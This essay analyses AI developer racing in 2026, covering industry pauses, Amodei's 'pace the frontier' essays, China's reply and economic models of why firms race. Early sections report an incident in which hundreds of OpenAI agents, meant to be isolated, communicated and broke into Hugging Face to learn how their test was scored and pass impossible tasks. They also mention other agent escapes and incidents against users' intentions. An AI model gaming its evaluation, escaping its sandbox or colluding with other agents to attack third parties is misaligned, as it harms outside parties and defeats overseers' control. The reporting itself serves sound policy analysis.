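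The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Someone who thought the risk was small could still want the option of slowing down as insurance, so a signature is weak evidence of the signer's risk estimate. Rivals could learn more from it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no single actor was willing to stop alone. Each company could now see that senior people at its competitors shared the worry, and that they all knew it.

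### The break-in and the August pause

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was automatically scored. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

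Rivals had good reason to trust this account. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. METR acknowledges that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that OpenAI could remove confidential information.

But the facts didn't settle what the break-in meant. One of the investigators called it a major warning shot in a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A sceptic could reply that one company had set up one test badly. An earlier report had also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer that already expected such behaviour had less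 reason to revise its estimate of the risk.

OpenAI was the first to change its conduct. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two separate causes: the break-in, and tests which suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability.

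The second cause matters because OpenAI had set that threshold for itself in advance. Under its safety policy, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development, not just before release, as 杨 explains in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. This was the closest equivalent in 2026 to the known threshold that helped players cooperate in the climate experiments, although only OpenAI had committed to it.

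Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that no single event had been decisive, but that capabilities had grown faster than researchers expected and several observations had shown some degree of misalignment. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that OpenAI had tools to monitor what a model intended to do but had not applied them to the test because it underestimated the system. OpenAI then extended monitoring to training and moved many researchers and much computing power to safety work, making this one of the clearest cases of a developer correcting a belief and then changing what it did.

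### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that the break-in showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

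The essay proposes three steps, with training continuing throughout. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

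Part of this plan predated the evidence. Anthropic had already called for binding audits of frontier models alongside an earlier Amodei essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In January, Amodei had said he would prefer slower progress. The urgency and the offer to let evaluators in unilaterally were new.

Berkowitz (2026) reports the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote within an hour that "Dario is right." Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also ruled out a share offering for OpenAI that year, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

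Agreement on the word "pace" still allowed a wide range of positions. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July statement.

### Beijing's reply

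In his essay, Amodei also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a plan to contain China. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

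China's reply is poor evidence that its leaders dismissed the danger. Rivals already have reason to discount each other's warnings, and this warning came with measures that would weaken China whether or not its leaders believed it. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

The two governments did take a small step together. The White House announced during President Xi Jinping's state visit in late September that it was moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds the move in a footnote to a later essay. A hotline doesn't restrain anyone, but it could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

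### What the developers did next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model and an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for capability research. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data.

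The table lists these measures alongside others from the same months. The entries on evaluators come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The entry on the Paris Call comes from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The evidence for OpenAI's second halt is weaker because it comes from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge.

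| When | Who | Measure | Direct effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Slower |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Halted training of its most capable models after another escape from a test environment | Slower, for an unknown time |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced employee-like access for six METR staff | None |
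| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | None |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Announced agreements with four outside assessors | None |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Slower |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced the 14-day wait | Slightly slower, if it lasts |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories promised to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They therefore remained free to keep racing, as did the developers that had not signed, which were the most likely to do so.

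The leading developers kept releasing new models in October and November. In October, Google described its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In November, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, three months after its worries about Astra had helped to stop a training run. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* the same month, and Alibaba unveiled Qwen4-Max, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. These releases don't rule out a slowdown, because each came out of earlier work, and a delay in pretraining that began in November would affect releases only months later.

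### Is it enough?

Amodei supports slowing AI development but not pausing it. In September he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He said current models are strong enough, so an extra year or two would now be well spent. But he added that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

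According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The lead may be shorter, since Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public model. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models.

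A six-week delay in pretraining, however, delays dangerous systems by less than six weeks, because other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates, with wide uncertainty, from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
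|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate an international deal. Under this plan, the United States would resume research only if China proved determined to race.

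Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. Häggström had compared developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened the first essay to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. This figure assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits, which is probably why it exceeds Lifland's estimate. Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

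A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the opposing case in numbers. If a company thinks AI will go well with 80% probability if it builds the technology quickly, but 60% if a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The calculation leaves out how the company's presence affects the rival. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a one-in-three chance of winning. Staying in then beats leaving only if its competition lowers the rivals' 60% by less than ten points, because

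⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 50% = 60%.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this effect is serious and calls the safety standard that Anthropic hopes its competitors will copy "woefully inadequate". Events that autumn provide some evidence for both Anthropic and Mowshowitz. Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea within days of Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had agreements with assessors two months later. But giving evaluators access slows a company only a little, so whether rivals copy the 14-day wait is a better test of Anthropic's influence.

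### Doubts about motives

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeals were a bid for regulations that suited them, or an "election-season psyop". Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI.

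Sacks's challenge was fair, because meeting it would be expensive for a developer that wasn't worried. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly met it. OpenAI's training halts and Anthropic's delay were voluntary and presumably expensive, though outsiders can't easily tell how expensive. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistle-blower would probably expose a fake delay.

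### Whose belief moved?

To slow a race, evidence usually has to change the mind of a developer that would have raced even against a cautious rival. Amodei was unlikely to be one, since his estimate of the risk was already high. In his first essay he gives no new estimate, and mostly revises his forecast of when serious harm could come and his view of what researchers could do with extra time. The second revision can favour restraint even if his estimate of the risk stays the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

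OpenAI fits the theory better, because Altman had said only that the risk was above zero, and the company took costly steps before he endorsed Amodei's essay. But the failure had happened on OpenAI's own systems, and even a company that cared nothing about extinction would have had to secure them to protect its reputation and avoid liability. If fear of a shared catastrophe had driven the pause, rivals that read the same METR report would probably have paused too. Anthropic announced no comparable delay until November, and Amodei said then that no incident had caused it.

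Musk's statement was the biggest reversal in words, but it did not commit his company, SpaceXAI, to anything. Hassabis had already said in January that he would probably support a universal pause. Zuckerberg did not change his position. If Meta or a Chinese developer is close enough to the front to put pressure on the leaders, its optimism could keep the race going whatever the others believe. If none is, the leaders can slow down for a while without being overtaken, even if they have not changed their minds about the danger.

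### What else changed at the same time

The break-in was one of several influences. Amodei listed faster progress first, and AI that speeds up its own development makes a lead both more valuable and more dangerous. Coxon's warning had also just reached a huge audience. Legal pressure came later. By October, the FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. These actions can't explain the August pause unless OpenAI expected them, but they could have influenced everything the companies did in November.

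The companies had financial reasons both for and against slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists their planned share offerings among the obstacles to a slowdown, because investors want growth. OpenAI postponed its offering, which supports the view that Altman was sincere, but it might have done so anyway because it had just let its agents attack another firm. Anthropic went ahead with its offering and disclosed the training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A reputation for caution may also appeal to customers and recruits.

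Nobody can say how many weeks of delay the evidence caused, because too much else was happening at the same time and there is no comparable case without the break-in. Given the timing, the break-in probably contributed to OpenAI's August pause, but its role in Anthropic's delay is much less certain. Public statements also don't show whether any leader came to see the risk as higher, because none of them gave comparable estimates before and after the break-in.

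Anthropic's next decision could be more informative. The company says it delayed pretraining because its alignment and security fell short of a higher standard, and that it will wait longer if necessary. If it published that standard and let its embedded evaluators report whether the company had met it before training resumed in January, outsiders could tell whether the delay was for safety or just suited the schedule. Rivals would also learn whether Anthropic holds back when it falls short of its own standard.

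## Is reckless racing due to misjudged risk, costs that fall on others, or a taste for risk?

The leading developers kept racing through most of 2026, although many of their leaders said they were worried. There are three common explanations for this kind of behaviour. A developer may underestimate the danger. It may understand the danger but ignore the harm to other people, which economists call an externality. Or it may want to win so badly that it accepts the risk. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a government that misdiagnoses the problem could spend years on an ineffective policy.

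### Three developers that make the same choice

In the running example the prize was worth 1. If it is worth V to a developer, racing against a rival that holds back beats sharing the prize in safety when

p < 0.4V ÷ (0.9V + L).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true risk is 20% and that a catastrophe causes a further loss of 5, counting everyone it harms. A developer that knows the risk, counts the whole loss and values the prize at 1 has a racing threshold of 0.4/5.9, or 6.8%, so it holds back if its rival does. Each developer in the table differs from this one in only one way.

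| Developer | Believed risk | Loss it counts | Value of the prize | Racing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5 | 1 | 6.8% |
| B | 20% | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| C | 20% | 5 | 5 | 21% |

All three developers race. C's prize and loss are both five times B's, so every payoff is five times as large for C. B and C therefore have the same threshold and rank their options identically, which means nobody could tell them apart by watching them race.

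C values winning more, which isn't strictly a taste for risk. Economists use that term for someone who prefers a gamble to its average payoff, such as a coin flip for the whole prize over half of it for certain. But a strong enough taste for risk would lead to the same choice, and a smaller gap between winning and losing would discourage both kinds of developer.

C also isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since it expects 2.6 from racing alone and 2.5 from holding back. Only people who value C's victory less than C does would call it reckless.

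### What would stop each developer

The table shows how the three developers respond to different policies when their rival holds back.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence convinces everyone that the risk is 20% | Holds back | Races | Races |
| Liability makes everyone count the full loss of 5 | Races | Holds back | Races |
| The prize shrinks by 10% | Races | Holds back | Holds back |
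| The prize shrinks by 30% | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| Racing costs a fixed fee of 0.11 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

Suppose three developers race recklessly for different reasons: A underestimates the risk of catastrophe, B doesn't count losses that fall on others, and C has a taste for risk. Evidence about the risk stops only A, because B and C already know the risk. Full liability stops only B, because A and C already count the whole loss. C holds back once winning is worth slightly less to it. A smaller prize eventually stops A and B too, but A needs a much larger cut.

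The fixed fee works on all three developers because they pay it for racing, whether or not there is a catastrophe. A penalty due only after a catastrophe works less well on an optimist like A, which thinks it will almost never have to pay. On top of the losses the developers already count, the penalty would have to exceed 0.1 to stop B, 0.5 to stop C and 2.1 to stop A.

A government that doesn't know why developers are racing should therefore prefer to charge for the dangerous act rather than for the disaster. The drawbacks are that somebody has to detect the act, and that the charge also slows down a developer whose low estimate of the risk is correct.

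*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives another reason to charge developers in advance: nobody would be left to collect damages after an existential catastrophe. A developer would forfeit the proposed deposit if it deployed a system without certification. The paper calculates that the deposit must be twice the loss each of two rivals would suffer, because a developer acting alone ignores its rival's loss. It concedes that no company or state could put up that much. A smaller deposit would still help, and the full rule is more realistic for disasters that people survive.

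But its algebra may overstate the deposit needed. In the equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the system is misaligned, whereas under the proposal it would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment. With the invented values used for this model earlier (a loss of 100 for each state and a 70% chance of alignment), the equations require a deposit of 200. If an uncertified developer were sure to lose its deposit, 60 would be enough. The difference is larger for a more optimistic developer. If it thought its system had a 95% chance of being aligned, it would expect to lose only 10 of the 200 under the equations, but the full 60 under the proposal.

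A binding limit on racing would also work without anyone knowing which of the three faults a developer has, and all three developers would benefit from one. If both sides race, A expects 0.225, B expects 0.2 and C expects 1, while mutual restraint would give them 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. A developer's support for regulation therefore doesn't reveal which fault it has.

### Racing because the rival does

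A developer may have none of these faults and still race. Suppose Developer D puts the risk at the true 20%, counts the full loss of 5 and values the prize at 1. It would hold back if its rival did. But against A, B or C, D expects −0.6 from racing and −0.92 from holding back. It therefore races, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same behaviour in their model of firms that divide resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would hurt a firm even if the firm stayed out of the race, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win. On this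 explanation, firms can race without misjudging the risk or having a taste for it.

It could also explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita says in the same article that calls for industry-wide rules need not come only from public spirit, since common limits would relieve a firm of the pressure to neglect safety. Executives who make such calls would then sincerely want the rules, partly out of self-interest.

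The critical size also affects what a government should do about resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, extra resources may make firms safer because they can do more safety work. Restricting computing power in a concentrated market could therefore increase that chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed when they compare markets with more or fewer firms, so their result on fragmentation doesn't cover a new entrant that brings its own money and chips.

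D matters for diagnosing real developers because A, B and C act differently from D only when no serious competitor is racing. Frontier developers have rarely, if ever, been in that situation.

### Why choices can't reveal beliefs about catastrophe

Economists usually infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Leonard Savage gave this method its standard form in 1954. In his framework, a person chooses between acts whose results depend on which state of the world is real. If the choices satisfy certain conditions, an observer can work out a single set of probabilities and a scale of values that explain every choice.

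Savage's method requires a given result to be worth the same in every state, and a catastrophe violates this requirement. Suppose you offer someone either $90 for certain or $100 if there is no AI catastrophe, with both sums payable afterwards. Money is useless after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so a person who puts the risk at 20% values the certain $90 at 0.8 × 90 = $72 and the conditional $100 at $80. They take the $100, and so does everybody else, however worried they are. An observer who followed Savage's method would assume that the $90 kept its full value in a catastrophe, and would expect anyone who put the risk at 20% to prefer it to an average of $80. The observer would therefore conclude that they all put the risk below 10%.

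Paying people now and having them repay later if the world survives would avoid this problem. But the terms they accept would also depend on how much they wanted cash now and whether each side trusted the other to pay.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) gives the example of an expert on a foreign election who believes a particular candidate will win, but considers that outcome such a disaster that no payment could matter if it happened. The expert's bets would therefore mislead anyone who used them as a forecast.

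Attitudes to risk can also depend on the state of the world. Baccelli imagines a husband who would become more cautious with money if his wife died. Savage's framework allows any attitude to risk, provided it is the same in every state. The husband violates this condition, as would a developer that was cautious when its technology worked and desperate when it failed.

Robert Aumann raised this objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023), Savage admitted that the problem was serious but was willing to live with it until somebody found something better.

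Tsakas gives an example that shows how far off we can be when we infer a person's beliefs from their decisions. A paralysed man may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think there is a 10% chance that he won't recover. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If it is worth twice as much to her in that case, her indifference implies that she thinks the chance is 18%.

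The general rule is that an observer can replace a person's probabilities with almost any others and explain the same choices equally well, as long as the values change to match:

new value in a state = old value × (old probability ÷ new probability).

If the observer halves the probability of a state and doubles the value of everything that happens in it, the expected payoffs stay the same. Observing more choices of the same kind won't show which probabilities the developer believes, because both sets fit those choices.

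### A way round the problem, and its limit

Tsakas proposes using a second uncertain event, called a proxy, in which the person has no stake once the main outcome is known. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial that gives him an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug or the placebo. Her bets on which one he got are therefore reliable, as long as each bet counts only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't.

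Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and at 30% if he didn't. The overall chance is 50%, so her probability of recovery, r, has to satisfy

0.6r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 2/3. From this we can also calculate that she puts his chance of recovery at about 53% with the placebo and 80% with the drug. The invented numbers 60% and 30% were enough to recover her beliefs without knowing how much she values money in either case.

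This might work for AI disasters that people survive, such as a costly attack on computer networks, but it can't work for extinction, because bets that extinction will happen would pay out only after everyone was dead.

Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs information beyond people's actual choices. One possibility is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were fixed at given values. Tsakas describes this method as cumbersome, but it could be quite practical for developers. An interviewer could ask an executive how high the risk would have to be before the company held back, whatever the executive thinks the risk is now.

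### Asking for probabilities

Charles Manski has long argued for asking people directly what they expect. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he points out that economists who study choices commonly assume people's expectations are correct and attribute everything else to their preferences.

Manski's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that proposers care about fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, each either selfish or fair and each with one of three sets of expectations about which offers will be accepted. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types who expect lower offers to be rejected too often.

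The same mistake is easy to make with AI developers. An analyst who assumed that all developers knew the true risk of 20% would conclude from A's racing that it counted a loss of no more than 1.1. The analyst would recommend liability, which wouldn't change A's choice. An analyst who assumed that every developer counted the full loss and valued the prize at 1 would make the opposite mistake about B and recommend a campaign to inform it of the danger, which B already understood.

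If the four developers in the example answered honestly, three questions would be enough to identify them all. Each question is about a race against a rival that holds back.

| Developer | How high is the risk if you race? | Above what risk would you hold back? | What if you had to bear the whole loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which underestimates the risk | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| B, which ignores harm to others | 20% | 21% | 7% |
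| C, which badly wants to win | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| D, which races because its rival does | 20% | 7% | 7% |

D puts the risk far above the level at which it says it would hold back, so only its rival's behaviour can explain why it is racing. The first question alone can't distinguish B, C and D, because all three answer 20%. Most published estimates of AI risk are answers to something like the first question, and many don't specify who is racing.

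Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for the probability of events such as losing their job. Manski suggests letting people give a range if they can't settle on one number, which would suit executives whose views on AI are vague. A developer that answered "between 5% and 25%" to the first question and 7% to the second would be saying it doesn't know whether it should race.

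Developers have reasons to distort both these answers and their public estimates of the risk. B, for example, would not want to admit that it ignores harm to others. Confidential staff surveys could help, as could comparing developers' answers with their behaviour. If a developer slowed down because of a new liability rule, that would be evidence that it had been ignoring part of the loss, even if it had told an interviewer otherwise.

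### How much of a race comes from the contest?

Gan also uses the three-company model of safety advances to measure how much different causes speed up a race. In the model's main version, the racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule for research effort that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe. They would use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, instead of 50%.

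The race differs from the common rule for two reasons. One is the contest, which rewards a company for arriving before its rivals. The other is the hazard externality, which arises because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

Gan compares the forces by asking how much one more month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for receiving the payoff a month later. A racing company requires 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from the delay itself, 0.5 from the externality, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest.

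The contest looks less dominant when Gan measures its effect on the chance of catastrophe. Removing only the contest would reduce the chance from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But removing only the externality would reduce it to 33%, leaving 39% of the gap attributable to the contest. The two forces multiply each other because a company that counts only a third of the danger it adds responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize.

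Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Samotsvety Forecasting gave that figure in 2022 as the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
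| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The lower the danger, the less of the gap the contest explains. In the 25% case, the externality is the larger cause on average.

These shares depend on what Gan leaves out. Each company in the model knows the danger exactly, so misjudged risk can't explain any of the race. The companies maximise only their own payoffs, and the common rule maximises only their combined payoff, so neither counts the harm to the public. The model's externality is therefore much narrower than the one B illustrates. Gan also holds each company's research share constant over the period, fixes its safety effort, and ignores its income from customers.

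More importantly, Gan assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match, rather than estimating it from data. This attributes to the contest whatever the other forces in the model can't explain, including anything that really comes from mistaken beliefs.

Gan reports that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, companies would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a contest. By extension, if the true figure were 75% but all three companies believed it was 12%, they would race at the assumed speed with no prize for coming first. If they believed it was 4%, even a common rule they designed together would allow that speed. The same 18-month race could therefore result from fierce competition between well-informed companies or from badly mistaken beliefs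 without any competition. The second possibility isn't far-fetched, since many researchers put the risk from AI at 5% or less.

Gan's results also suggest that one company's restraint would achieve much less than the common rule. If one of the three companies adopted the rule's pace alone, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is more than three times what every surviving company keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

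In the model, both forces would disappear if every company published all its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would take into account all the danger its research added. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too. The result also depends on companies knowing the danger, since companies that badly underestimated it would agree on a reckless pace.

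### Did risk-takers race harder in the laboratory?

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closest to testing whether a taste for risk drives unsafe racing, because its design removed misjudged risk and harm to others as causes. Players knew exactly how each unsafe choice affected their chance of a setback, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from the safest, which paid 28 units of experimental money either way, to the riskiest, which paid 2 or 70. Participants who picked riskier gambles chose unsafe development slightly less often, though the difference could easily be chance. If a taste for risk made people race recklessly, they should have chosen it more often. In the fullest analysis, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice were about 11% lower for someone who picked the riskiest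 gamble than for someone who picked the safest, with a plausible range from 34% lower to 21% higher. A rival's unsafe move had a far larger effect.

This is fairly good evidence that ordinary attitudes to risk matter little in a game like this. It is weaker evidence about the people who run AI companies, because the largest payment in the gambles was worth £1.40, and someone who is careful with small sums might still risk a company. The prize was also the same for everyone, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when one player wants to win much more than another, as C does.

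The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 27% in one analysis and 34% in another, but only the second result was statistically significant. After making an unsafe move, players were more likely to make another if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that combined all these situations, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

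The payoffs help explain why rivals' moves mattered so much. Suppose each player had to choose either safe or unsafe development for an entire race of nine rounds, the average length. If both chose safe development, they would earn 59 units each. The table shows what a player could expect to earn by always choosing unsafe development.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
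|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 12 | 7 |

A player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival would earn only about 5 units, so unsafe development was always the better choice against an unsafe rival. Against a safe rival, it was the better choice only in the 10% group. Players in that group therefore did best by choosing unsafe development whatever their rival did, and two unsafe players could expect to earn slightly more than two safe ones. The other two groups were in an assurance game, where each player did best by matching their rival. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. This fits the incentives, although real players could switch between rounds, and a single well-timed unsafe move could win the prize at little risk.

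Many of the players therefore resemble D, who races because its rival does. A follow-up experiment could look for players like A, B and C by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could hide the true risk from some players and then reveal it, make an unsafe player's setback wipe out the other player's earnings too, and vary the size of the prize. They could also pair some players with a computer that always played safe. Unsafe choices against the computer couldn't be a response to its behaviour, so they would have to come from the player's own beliefs or values.
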